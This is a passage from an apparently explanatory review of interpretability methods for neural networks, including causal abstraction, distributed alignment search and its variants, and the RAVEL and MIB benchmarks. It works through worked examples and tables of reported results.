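These results measure correlation. To test whether blocks control the output, Fel and colleagues set their values in the image generator SDXL. Varying the values in the pretzel block produced different kinds of pretzel, and blocks for hats, men and coffee behaved similarly. Fel and colleagues present example images as evidence, but have no high-level model that predicts what each edit should do. Blocks also leave a reconstruction error, so they don't restore the bijection. Fel and colleagues expect blocks to suit language and video less well, because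 concepts there may have a hierarchical or temporal structure.

### Learning the high-level model as well

All these methods require a person to propose the high-level model. A person can do this for a task such as adding two numbers, but not for one that nobody knows how to solve by hand. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) tries to learn the high-level model from measurements of the low-level one.

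Saulus and colleagues assume that low-level variables influence one another only through a small number of hidden factors. If ten neurons affect ten others through one factor, 20 links replace 100 direct connections. Each factor is a function of the variables that feed into it, and the factors become the variables of the high-level model. They prove that this model is an exact transformation of the low-level one. The high-level model need not be a constructive abstraction, because a neuron may belong to several factors. For the same reason, a hard intervention on a neuron may correspond to an interventional on the factors, which changes their mechanisms without fixing their values.

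The factors are hidden, so the next problem is to recover them. Saulus and colleagues assume that each factor has "anchors", at least one variable that feeds into it and no other factor, and at least one that it alone influences. A small example shows how this helps. Suppose the first factor influences X4 and X5, and the second influences X5 and X6:

| Variable | Feeds into | Variables it affects |
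|---|---|---|
| X1 | First factor | X4, X5 |
| X2 | Both factors | X4, X5, X6 |
| X3 | Second factor | X5, X6 |

The data show only the last column. The lists for X1 and X3 contain no shorter list, so these variables are anchors, and each anchor's list is also its factor's list. Under the anchor assumption, the links between variables and factors are unique apart from the order of the factors. A factor's values are less certain, because any reversible relabelling of them fits equally well. If the factors are linear functions of the variables, only their scale and offset are undetermined.

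The learning method fits a model of this form to data from ordinary runs and interventions. It maximises the probability of the observed values while requiring anchors, few links and no loops. For a neural network, it can also require every link to run from an earlier layer to a later one.

Saulus and colleagues tested the method on simulated systems with 16 to 128 variables and three to eight factors. For each type of system they generated five examples, trained 60 models on each, and kept the one that best predicted held-out data. They measured the correlation between the learned factors and the true ones. When the mechanisms into the factors, the mechanisms out of them, or both were linear, the correlation averaged 0.83 over 13 experiments.

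A correlation of this size needs a baseline, because mixtures of the true factors also correlate with them. In the six settings reported in detail, the learned factors scored between 0.73 and 0.93, while randomly rotated true factors scored between 0.64 and 0.70. The method therefore found more than the right subspace, although in the hardest setting the margin over the baseline was only 0.05. When both kinds of mechanism were nonlinear, the ordinary correlation fell to 0.63. A measure that allows for nonlinear relabelling gave 0.70 with 16 variables and 0.79 with 64.

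All these systems satisfied the method's assumptions, which may not hold for a trained network. In a fully connected layer with no zero weights, every neuron affects every neuron in the next layer, so the lists of affected variables are identical and can't be used to identify anchors. The method would have to ignore weak connections to find any structure. Saulus and colleagues also applied it to a network that decides whether a number is divisible by 6, where the natural concepts are divisibility by 2 and by 3, but they analysed the learned model only qualitatively.

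## Features learned from a causal model

Masks and sparse probes select from features that have already been learned, while other methods use supervision to learn the feature directions themselves. A linear probe learns them from labels that give the concept's value for each input. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns them from a high-level causal model, which predicts what the network should output when activations are swapped between inputs.

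### Linear probes as translations

A linear probe with a k × n weight matrix W uses the activation vector h only through the k weighted sums W·h. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues extend these sums to a complete translation. The row space of W contains all linear combinations of its rows, and it has k dimensions if no row is a combination of the others. The null space contains the directions in which h can move without changing any of the sums. The two spaces are perpendicular and together span the activation space.

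We choose k perpendicular unit vectors that span the row space and n − k that span the null space, and use them as the rows of a new matrix. This matrix is orthogonal, so the translation is bijective. The first k features form the concept's group, and the others belong to no concept.

The small network that outputs True if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8 has hidden neurons h₁ = 0.94·x₁ − 0.34·x₂ and h₂ = 0.34·x₁ + 0.94·x₂. A probe with weights (−0.34, 0.94) recovers x₂ exactly, and the perpendicular direction, (0.94, 0.34), recovers x₁. These two directions give the same rotation we found earlier from the network's weights, so every swap succeeds.

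A perfect probe can also lead to a bad translation. In the network that stores x₁ along a = (1, 0) and x₂ along b = (0.5, 0.87), a probe with weights (0, 1.15) reads x₂ without error. The resulting features are 0.87·x₂ and x₁ + 0.5·x₂, and we saw that swaps fail in these coordinates. Swapping the probe's feature moves the activation vector along (0, 1), but a change in x₂ moves it along b. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) makes the general point that the direction for reading a concept can differ from the direction for changing it.

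The network may also never use the information that the probe reads. Suppose we give the AND network a third hidden neuron, which copies x₂ but has no effect on the output. A probe that puts all its weight on this neuron always predicts x₂ correctly. Swapping the neuron never changes the output, so its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 75 per cent, the same as for the unedited network.

A more powerful probe doesn't solve this problem. Geiger and colleagues note that an unrestricted probe measures how much information the activations contain about the concept, while a restricted one measures how easily we can extract it. Neither quantity depends on how the later layers use the information.

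### Distributed alignment search

DAS trains the directions on the effects of swaps. Geiger and colleagues introduced it in their 2023 paper on distributed representations. The researcher chooses a trained network, a layer, a high-level model and the number of features for each concept. The method then repeats five steps:

1. Draw a base input and a source input for each concept to be swapped.
2. Make the swap in the high-level model and record its output, y*.
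3. Run the network on the same inputs and multiply the layer's activation vectors by an orthogonal matrix Q.
4. Replace the chosen features of the base with those of the source, multiply by Qᵀ, and run the rest of the network.
5. Adjust Q to make the network more likely to output y*.

Steps 3 and 4 are the distributed interchange intervention described earlier. The loss is the cross-entropy between the network's output and the high-level model's prediction:

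loss = −log p(y* | base, sources, Q), summed over the training examples

Here p is the probability the network assigns to y* after the swap. We can't train on the IIA directly, because it depends only on how many answers are right, and a tiny change in Q usually leaves that number unchanged. The cross-entropy changes smoothly with Q, so gradient descent can reduce it.

The gradient passes back through the network's later layers to Q, but the weights of those layers stay the same. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) stresses that both the network and the high-level model are fixed and that DAS trains only the alignment.

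An ordinary gradient step would change the entries of Q independently, so Q would soon stop being orthogonal and Qᵀ would no longer undo it. Geiger and colleagues avoid this with a differentiable parameterisation, for which they refer to the software library PyTorch. Training adjusts unrestricted numbers, and a formula turns whatever values they take into an orthogonal matrix. In two dimensions, a single angle is enough. In n dimensions, one common method puts n(n − 1)/2 numbers above the diagonal of a matrix, their negatives below it and zeros on it, then takes the matrix exponential, which is always a rotation.

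If we swap only one concept, the whole procedure needs just the k rows of Q that belong to it. Let R be the matrix of these rows, and let h_b and h_s be the activation vectors of the base and the source. The new activation vector is

h′ = h_b + Rᵀ(R·h_s − R·h_b)

The difference in brackets is the change in the k features, and Rᵀ converts it back into a change in the neurons. Rotating the k rows among themselves doesn't affect h′, so DAS finds a subspace for each concept but doesn't determine the individual directions inside it. This is harmless by the theorem of Zaghw and colleagues.

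### One training step

Suppose the network solves hierarchical equality and has 16 neurons in its first hidden layer. We assign eight features each to Y1 and Y2, the variables that represent whether the first and second pairs are equal. We reuse the earlier swap, which takes the value of Y1 from (square, triangle, triangle, triangle) and puts it into the run on (triangle, triangle, triangle, square). With this swap, the algorithm outputs True.

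In the network, we compute 16 features for each input. We combine the first eight from the source with the last eight from the base, multiply the result by Qᵀ and run the remaining layers. At the start of training, Q is arbitrary, and each half of the features probably contains information about both pairs. Suppose the network therefore gives True a probability of only 0.30, so the loss is −ln 0.30, or 1.20. Gradient descent slightly adjusts the 120 free parameters in Q, and if the probability rises to 0.35, the loss falls to 1.05.

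One pair of inputs gives little information about the right rotation. For example, the small network that outputs True if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8 has a hidden layer that rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, so Q has one angle to learn. The table gives h₁ + h₂, calculated from the network's formulas, after swapping in the first statement from each of two sources. The base is (0, 1), and the algorithm predicts True in both cases.

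| Angle of the first feature | Sum with source (1, 1) | Sum with source (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 1.54 | 1.88 |
| 10 degrees | 1.74 | 1.94 |
| 20 degrees | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| 30 degrees | 1.94 | 1.71 |

Training with source (1, 1) alone would push the angle past the correct value to 32.5 degrees, where the sum is largest, while training with source (1, 0) alone would settle at 10 degrees. The angle stays near 20 degrees only when training combines many pairs. But every angle between about 14 and 23 degrees gives the right output for all 16 swaps of the first statement, because small changes in the sum don't move it across the network's threshold. Slightly different features can therefore all have a perfect IIA.

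### The original experiments

Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on hierarchical equality. They represented each object by a random vector, and their network, which had three hidden layers, made no errors even on objects that were not in its training data. They then trained Q on 640,000 examples, some swapping one relation and some swapping both, balanced so that guessing would score 50 per cent. Training Q took less than ten minutes on one graphics card.

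They compared the standard algorithm with two others that also solve the task. One has a variable only for whether the first pair is equal, and the other has a variable only for the first object. The table gives the IIA for layers of 16 neurons, with eight features for each concept.

| Layer | Both relations | First relation only | First object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
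| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The standard algorithm fits the first layer perfectly, and even one feature per relation gives a score of 0.88. Geiger and colleagues measured these scores on the training data and took the best of three training runs.

The 0.90 for the first relation alone must be lower than the best achievable score. Tests of both relations include swaps of the first one by itself, so the perfect alignment for both relations already contains a nearly perfect one for the first, which the search didn't find. A low DAS score can therefore mean that gradient descent stopped at a poor solution. It can also mean that the layer stores the concept in a way no rotation can separate, as later work by Sutter and colleagues suggests for the third layer of a similar network.

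Geiger and colleagues used two baselines without rotations. The first searched over groups of neighbouring neurons and scored at most 0.60 for the standard algorithm. The second rounded the learned Q to an assignment of whole neurons. It found the largest entry of Q, matched the corresponding neuron and feature, crossed out both, and repeated until every feature had a neuron. This gave the 0.73 mentioned earlier. The search over neighbouring neurons was evidently not exhaustive, since the second baseline also used whole neurons and scored higher.

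A good score for an equality relation does not show how the network stores it. The features for Y1 might hold the two objects themselves for a later layer to compare, in which case copying both objects from the source would also transfer the relation. To check this, Geiger and colleagues fixed the first rotation and trained a second one within the features for Y1 to look for the identity of the first object. The second rotation scored about 0.51, no better than guessing. They concluded that the network represents equality separately from the objects themselves, although the test covers only representations that a rotation can isolate.

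Their other experiment tested the same question but had a different result. They used a BERT model that predicts whether one sentence implies another that differs by one word. For example, "in a taxi" implies "in a car". Negation reverses the direction, so "not playing instruments" implies "not playing sitars", but not the other way around. The high-level model has one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the differing word in the first sentence implies the one in the second.

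Geiger and colleagues searched the 768 activations of a marker token that BERT uses for its final classification. In the ninth of its 12 layers, 256 features for each variable gave an IIA of 1.00. Their best assignment of whole neurons, obtained by rounding, reached only 0.51. But a second rotation inside the features for word implication found the identity of one of the two words, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The features therefore mostly stored the two words rather than the relation between them. Both descriptions predict the results of swapping the relation, so the second rotation was needed to distinguish them.

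Untrained networks perform at chance, and DAS could not raise the IIA in small ones. The IIA did increase as the hidden layer was made orders of magnitude larger than the 16 numbers in the input, because a large random network contains many accidental mechanisms that DAS can find.

### Learning the size of the subspace

The original method needs a separate run for each number of features tried. For a layer with 1,024 neurons, that could mean 1,024 runs for a single concept. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) replaced this search with Boundless DAS, a version that learns the number of features together with the rotation.

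Each concept occupies a block of neighbouring features between two boundaries, b₁ and b₂. Neighbouring features are no real restriction, since Q can put any direction in any position. A mask determines how much of feature i to take from the source:

mᵢ = sigmoid((i − b₁)/β) · sigmoid((b₂ − i)/β)

The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the mask is close to 1 well inside the block and close to 0 well outside it. β sets how soft the block's edges are. For a block from 0 to 10 with β = 1, feature 8 takes 88 per cent of its value from the source and feature 12 takes 12 per cent. With β = 0.1, the shares are almost exactly 100 and 0 per cent. Training starts with soft edges, which let the gradient move the boundaries, and gradually reduces β. For the final test, each mᵢ is set to exactly 0 or 1.

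Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters that its developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. The prompt gives two prices and an amount, and asks the model to answer "Yes" only if the amount lies between the prices. Alpaca answered correctly 85 per cent of the time. They tested four algorithms that solve the task perfectly:

- **Left boundary.** One variable records whether the amount is above the lower price.
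- **Both boundaries.** A second variable also records whether it is below the higher price.
- **Mid-point.** A variable holds the middle of the price range, and the last step compares the amount's distance from it with half the width of the range.
- **Bracket.** A single variable holds both prices.

The highest scores came from a search over seven of the 32 layers and a range of token positions.

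| Algorithm | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Both boundaries | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Mid-point | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket | 0.72 | 0.60 |

On a scale where a random rotation scores 0 and the model's own accuracy scores 1, these results are 1.14, 1.03, 0.40 and 0.48. Scores can exceed 1 because a swap can make the model answer correctly where it would otherwise have made an error. The two boundary algorithms clearly describe Alpaca better than the other two, and they are compatible because an algorithm that checks both boundaries also checks the left one.

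The scores for the boundary algorithms were also concentrated in a few places. The model finished the comparison around layer 10, a token or two after the amount, and later copied the result to the last token of the prompt. Each variable took up only 5 to 10 per cent of the layer's 4,096 dimensions.

Wu and colleagues then kept the learned alignment fixed and changed the task. An alignment trained on the price range from 5.49 to 8.49 dollars scored 0.95 on the range from 2.51 to 5.51, about the same as Alpaca's accuracy there. Adding irrelevant text to the prompt, or asking for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No", left the scores at 0.83, compared with an accuracy of 0.84. On inputs that Alpaca gets wrong, the IIA was still 0.71. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model uses the same mechanism for these inputs and narrowly misses the right answer.

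These transfer tests matter because Boundless DAS also reached an IIA of 69 per cent in an untrained model of the same size, compared with 66 per cent for always giving the most frequent answer. But the untrained model's IIA fell to zero in all the transfer tests, and when Wu and colleagues applied the alignment to another untrained model.

An IIA of 100 per cent would show that a causal description is correct, though perhaps not the only correct one. Wu and colleagues are more cautious about interpreting a low IIA, because the model might store the variable nonlinearly or follow an algorithm that nobody tested. None of the four algorithms could be expected to reach 100 per cent, since they never make mistakes and Alpaca does.

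### Learning where to intervene

With Boundless DAS, the researcher still has to choose the layer and the token. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) trains a separate alignment for every layer and every position in a sentence template. This works if all the sentences have the same form, but German and Dutch put embedded verbs at the end, so the study had to leave out the verb position for these languages. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) applies DAS to how language models keep track of a person's pronouns, where the relevant words can be far apart.

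Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *HyperDAS* that a model doesn't always store facts about a person or place at the last token of the name, although this is a common simplifying assumption. They train a second transformer, called a hypernetwork, to choose the tokens and the subspace for each pair of inputs. The hypernetwork receives a plain-language description of the concept and can read the studied model's activations for the base and source inputs.

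Suppose the concept is "the country of a city", the base is "Vienna is in" and the source is "I love Paris". The hypernetwork pairs the last token of "Vienna" with "Paris" and selects a subspace for the country. The swap replaces the component of Vienna's activation vector in that subspace with the one from Paris, and the model continues the base with "France".

The hypernetwork chooses tokens by giving every pair of a base token and a source token a score between 0 and 1. It also scores the option of leaving each base token unchanged. During training, a base token can receive a weighted mixture of several source tokens, because choosing a single source token would give no useful gradient. A penalty discourages using one source token for several base tokens, and its weight increases from zero in the second half of training. In the final test, the method keeps only pairs in which each token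 is the other's best match.

To choose the subspace, HyperDAS starts from a learned matrix R₀ with perpendicular directions and reflects them. The hypernetwork produces a vector v for the concept and the inputs, and the new matrix is

R = R₀·(I − 2·v·vᵀ/(vᵀ·v))

where I is the identity matrix. This operation, a Householder transformation, reflects every direction in the plane or higher-dimensional surface perpendicular to v. For example, v = (1, −1) turns the direction (1, 0) into (0, 1). Reflections preserve lengths and angles, so the directions in R remain perpendicular whatever v is. Sun and colleagues used 128 directions in the 4,096-dimensional activations of the language model Llama 3 8B.

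Sun and colleagues trained HyperDAS on RAVEL, a benchmark that tests whether a method can change one attribute of something, such as a scientist's field of study, without changing others, such as the year of birth. The correct answer comes from the source if the prompt is about the attribute that the swap targets, and from the base otherwise. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* lists another variant, MDAS, which is also trained to change one attribute without affecting others. Sun and colleagues reported that HyperDAS achieved the best results on RAVEL at the time.

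The extra flexibility makes the results harder to interpret. A hypernetwork with access to both the target attribute and the question in the prompt could compare them and leave the activations unchanged whenever they differ. It would score well on isolation without finding separate features for the two attributes. Sun and colleagues mask the base prompt to block this kind of trivial solution. They also acknowledge a broader risk that a powerful method injects new information into the model instead of finding what the model already represents.

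All these versions need a high-level model that can compute the answer for every swap. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* replaces that model with a declaration of the possible answers and how their probabilities should depend on the concept's value. The researcher has less to write, but the declaration doesn't describe an algorithm. The method works on a subspace that separate interchange interventions have already tested.

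*Model Alignment Search* (Grant) aligns one network with another. The method learns an invertible linear map for each network and looks for a subspace that both share. A researcher can then transfer a value, such as the number of items in a counting task, from one network to the other, even if their architectures differ. The method can show that two networks use interchangeable representations without giving a readable account of either.

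### Training the network to fit the algorithm

Interchange intervention training, or IIT, uses the same kind of loss as DAS but trains the network's weights. The researcher fixes an alignment in advance, for example by assigning the first neuron to the first statement. Training then adjusts the weights until swapping that neuron's value has the effects the high-level model predicts. Geiger and colleagues reused this loss for DAS by freezing the weights and training the alignment.

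In the network that rotates its inputs by 20 degrees, DAS learns to rotate the activations back. IIT could instead change the weights so that the first neuron holds x₁, and copying that neuron would then work.

A high IIA after DAS is therefore evidence about how the original network works. After IIT, a high IIA is evidence that training gave the network the intended structure, which may be useful in itself, but we can't infer from it whether the network had that structure before IIT or would have acquired it from ordinary training.

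### High-level models that are partly right

DAS can find only the concepts in the high-level model, and for most tasks no simple algorithm fits the whole network. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) studied a small case in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which it learned to do without errors, and examined what the model had computed by each layer.

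They wrote seven high-level models, each with one intermediate variable that holds one of the numbers, the sum of two of them, or the total. The table shows each model's prediction for a swap with base 2 + 3 + 4 and source 6 + 1 + 9, an example chosen so that all seven predictions differ.

| Variable taken from the source | Calculation | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|
| X | 6 + 3 + 4 | 13 |
| Y | 2 + 1 + 4 | 7 |
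| Z | 2 + 3 + 9 | 14 |
| X + Y | 7 + 4 | 11 |
| Y + Z | 2 + 10 | 12 |
| X + Z | 15 + 3 | 18 |
| X + Y + Z | 16 | 16 |

For each model and layer, DAS searched for the variable in a subspace of the layer's activations across all the tokens. Subspaces of 64, 128 and 256 dimensions gave similar results. DAS could find each of the three numbers separately up to the fourth of the 12 layers, but only the total by layer 11.

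The causal model for the total had a perfect score in every layer, though the early layers may not have added the numbers yet. Copying the three separate numbers from the source also makes the network output the source's total, so the score shows only that the subspace was large enough to carry everything about the input that affects the answer.

Between layers 4 and 11, every other model was only partly accurate. The models for X + Y and for Z were the most accurate, as one would expect if the network adds the first two numbers before adding the third. Pîslar and colleagues attribute this order to GPT-2's attention, which excludes later tokens. When the network processes Y, it can already use X but not Z.

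They explain the partial scores by supposing that a layer represents different quantities for different inputs. They therefore combine several high-level models into one whose intermediate variable depends on the input. The combined model might add X and Y first for some inputs and Y and Z first for others. For the remaining inputs, it computes the answer directly, without an intermediate variable.

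A model with no intermediate variables is always faithful, because it doesn't describe what happens inside the network. Pîslar and colleagues therefore report both faithfulness, which is the IIA, and strength, which is the number of inputs that the combined model explains with an intermediate variable. When a higher IIA is required, the combined model generally explains fewer inputs. In experiments on addition and on a Boolean logic task, combined models explained more inputs than single ones at every level of faithfulness.

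*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) handled partial success more simply. It took 1,000 examples and linked each pair for which swaps worked in both directions. It then looked for the largest set in which every example was linked to every other, and claimed only for that set that the network followed the algorithm. The combined models also offer other algorithms for the inputs that the first algorithm doesn't explain.

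Both approaches choose the inputs according to how well the swaps work, which makes a high IIA easier to reach. That IIA means little unless we also know how many inputs it covers and whether the same division into groups predicts the results of new swaps. The partial scores in GPT-2's middle layers could also arise because a layer represents X + Y for every input, but along a curve that DAS captures only in part. The division of the inputs would then reflect the limits of the rotation.

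## How learned features are tested, and how the tests can mislead

The meaning of a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) depends on which swaps we try. For example, if we copy a layer's whole activation vector from the source to the base, the target concept takes its source value, but so does every other concept in the layer. A good test therefore includes prompts on which the swap should change nothing. It also uses inputs from outside the training data, because a method with many parameters can fit its training pairs without finding anything general.

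### Changing one fact about a city

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark, *RAVEL*, that meets both requirements. It covers five kinds of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each kind has four to six attributes. For the 3,552 cities, these are country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude.

Suppose we want to find the features that carry a city's continent. The base prompt is "Paris is in the continent of", and the source is a sentence about Tokyo. After we swap the features, the model should answer "Asia" instead of "Europe". If we make the same swap in the prompt "People in Paris speak", the model should still answer "French". The cause score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute as intended. The isolation score is the share that leave another attribute unchanged, averaged over the other attributes. The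 final score is the average of the two:

disentanglement = ½ · (cause + isolation)

The benchmark separates training data from test data in one of two ways, by keeping either some entities or some prompt templates out of training.

Huang and colleagues compared eight methods on the language model Llama 2 7B. They swapped features at the last token of the entity's name and reported each method's percentage score at its best layer.

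| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Mask over neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Multi-task mask | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Ordinary DAS trains only on swaps that should change the answer. With its features, a swap aimed at any attribute of a city also tended to change the continent and the time zone. Multi-task DAS, or MDAS, adds a second term to the loss for prompts about the other attributes:

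loss = loss for changing the target + average loss for keeping each other attribute

This extra training improved the score by 3.6 points on new entities and 8.3 points on new prompts.

A swap with no effect gives a baseline for these scores. If the model answers every unedited prompt correctly, such a swap fails the cause tests but passes all the isolation tests, so it scores about 50 per cent. Huang and colleagues generally kept only prompts that the model answers correctly, so this baseline should be roughly right. PCA and the sparse autoencoder scored below it, and even MDAS scored only 10 to 16 points above it.

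The comparison also put PCA and the sparse autoencoder at a disadvantage. Huang and colleagues chose features from both with a sparse probe, which selects features that correlate with the attribute, whereas masks and DAS are trained on the effects of swaps. A low score for PCA or the autoencoder could therefore mean that its features were poor or that the probe selected the wrong ones.

Some attributes were hard to separate with any method. Swapping a city's country tended to change its language, and swapping its latitude tended to change its longitude. All five supervised methods in this comparison had trouble with the same pairs, but language and continent could be separated. This suggests that the difficulty comes partly from how the model stores these facts. The isolation score for the country features that MDAS found also rose with depth, from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

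### Comparing methods across tasks

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared methods on more tasks and models. One of its two tracks tests how well a method can find a given causal variable. The models are Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 Small, although not every model takes part in every task. The tasks and variables are:

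- **Multiple-choice questions.** The variables are the position of the correct answer and its letter. One set of questions is about the colours of objects, and the other, ARC Easy, is about school science.
- **Two-digit addition.** The variable records whether to carry a one.
- **Facts about cities.** The variables are three attributes from RAVEL: country, continent and language.
- **Indirect object identification.** The model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The variables are the position and the identity of the repeated name.

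For addition, suppose the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47. The base equals 42, which involves carrying a one. The source involves no carrying, so swapping the carry variable should change the base's answer to 32.

The multiple-choice test has to distinguish two variables that normally vary together. Suppose the base has options A to D and the fourth is correct, while the source has options P to S and the second is correct.

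| Variable taken from the source | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Neither | D |
| Position of the correct answer | B |
| Letter of the correct answer | Q |

If the source also used the letters A to D, both swaps would predict B and the test could not tell them apart.

Mueller and colleagues trained masks on swaps to choose among neurons, principal components and sparse autoencoder features. This removes the disadvantage that PCA and autoencoders had in RAVEL. The table gives IIA percentages for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

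| Method | Answer position, colours | Answer position, science | Carry | Continent | Country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 74 (84) | 54 (65) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) |
| Mask over neurons | 66 (73) | 69 (82) | 47 (58) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) |
| Mask over principal components | 53 (74) | 72 (83) | 37 (56) | 62 (74) | 48 (54) |
| Mask over sparse autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 55 (67) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) |
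| Whole activation vector | 46 (68) | 47 (72) | 35 (45) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) |

DAS had the highest average in every column, which is unsurprising because it is the only method here that trains the feature directions themselves on swaps. Mueller and colleagues treat its scores as a target for methods that learn features without a causal model.

Sparse autoencoder features were generally no better than plain neurons, even with the same kind of mask. Mueller and colleagues used publicly available autoencoders and looked for concepts they had chosen in advance, so the result doesn't measure how useful autoencoders are for discovering concepts that nobody has thought of.

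A method's score in its best layer can mislead readers about how well it separates concepts. On the science questions, swapping Gemma's whole activation vector transferred the answer's letter perfectly in the best layer, while DAS scored 94 per cent. But swapping the whole vector transfers one variable easily because it copies everything. Averaged over layers, the whole vector scored 63 per cent and DAS scored 88.

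No method produced convincing evidence of a carry variable. In Gemma, DAS averaged 31 per cent and the mask over neurons averaged 33 per cent, which Mueller and colleagues describe as chance level. Llama's scores were higher, perhaps because its tokenizer represents a number such as 25 as a single token. The models may not add by carrying, or they may store the carry along a curve that these methods can't isolate.

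On the indirect-object task, the score is the squared error in predicting the model's preference between the two names, so lower is better. DAS scored 2.20 for the position variable and 2.08 for the name, compared with 2.45 and 2.82 for swapping the outputs of whole attention heads. Mueller and colleagues ran this test only on GPT-2 Small.

Later in 2025, a public competition invited new entries to the benchmark. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that one team entered this track, with two nonlinear versions of DAS. The simpler one passes the features through the tanh function, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. The other also uses a small neural network during training. Both did much better than ordinary DAS in Llama on facts about cities, averaging 70 per cent for country, for example, compared with 58. On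 addition, however, the simpler version scored 53 per cent and ordinary DAS 54.

Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods may compute the variable themselves, and the competition had no control to rule this out.

### Separate in the data, mixed when steered

Both benchmarks test features by intervening on them, which can reveal effects that correlations miss. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, the study of generated sentences by Mueller and colleagues described earlier, most sparse autoencoder features were informative about only one concept, yet steering them also affected unrelated concepts.

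In the correlations, each concept was spread over many features, and a probe generally needed about ten of them to reach its best accuracy. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that steering a single feature might fail to change its target but would leave other concepts alone. Instead, steering a single feature changed its target but also affected other concepts.

They measured these side effects in two ways. As an example with invented numbers, suppose we steer the main feature for each of three concepts and record the size of each effect.

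| Feature steered | Effect on tense | Effect on voice | Effect on sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Voice | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Sentiment | 6 | 1 | 7 |

The selectivity of the tense feature is its effect on tense divided by the sum of its effects on the other concepts, or 4/(1 + 3) = 1. The independence of tense is the same effect divided by the sum of the other features' effects on tense, or 4/(2 + 6) = 0.5. So a feature can be fairly selective even if other features easily change its concept.

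The ratios reported earlier were average selectivity scores. Average independence scores were similar, between 0.23 and 0.76. The best individual scores were much higher, so some concepts were easier to control separately than others. Making two concepts strongly correlated in the autoencoders' training data did not much change the overall pattern of side effects.

One possible explanation is that the features that detect a concept in the input are not the ones that control it in the output. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier work that found almost no overlap between the two groups. Mueller's team chose its features by their correlation with the input, so it may have steered features that detect the concept but don't control it in the output.

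The experiment used sentences from a simple grammar with only four labelled concepts. It measured changes only in a probe's reading of the last layer, not in the text the model writes.

### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

If features describe how a model solves a task, they should help us predict when it will fail. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this on Llama 3 8B Instruct with five tasks, including the price-range task from the Alpaca experiments. They made the model less accurate by changing the prompts, for example by replacing dollars with lira or adding spelling mistakes.

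Their main method, counterfactual simulation, has three steps:

1. Use DAS to find the features that carry an important variable when the model solves ordinary prompts correctly.
2. Run the model on a new prompt and record the values of those features.
3. Insert the values into runs on several prompts that the model is known to answer correctly, and check how well the outputs match the high-level model's predictions.

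If the outputs match well, the method predicts that the model's answer to the new prompt is correct, because a model that has computed the variable correctly should produce a value that also works in other prompts.

Huang and colleagues measured success by the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The table compares counterfactual simulation with two methods that need no causal model. One uses the probability the model assigns to its own answer, and the other trains a probe on the last token of the prompt to predict whether the answer is correct.

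| Task and change | Model's confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, lira instead of dollars | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Indirect objects, names from another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Facts about cities, different examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Exam questions (MMLU), with a distracting passage | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

Counterfactual simulation gave the best predictions in eight of the ten changed settings. Tests on familiar prompts would not have revealed this advantage. On the original price task, the probe scored 0.96 and counterfactual simulation 0.91. Changing the currency reduced the probe's score by a third but had little effect on counterfactual simulation. The probe had apparently relied on clues that worked only for the original prompts.

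The method depends on a good high-level model. MMLU covers subjects from law to algebra, and its questions share little except their multiple-choice format. On unchanged MMLU questions, the language model's confidence predicted its mistakes slightly better than counterfactual simulation, with a score of 0.81 versus 0.79.

Features with a higher IIA generally gave better predictions, but some features in early layers had a high IIA and still predicted mistakes poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model easily computes the variables these features represent, whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. They propose using predictive success to choose between features with similar IIA.

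### A direction that works for the wrong reason

A swap can also produce the predicted output without using the network's normal mechanism. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls this an interpretability illusion. This happens when a direction combines two components. One varies with the concept but has no effect on the output, and the other could affect the output but normally stays inactive.

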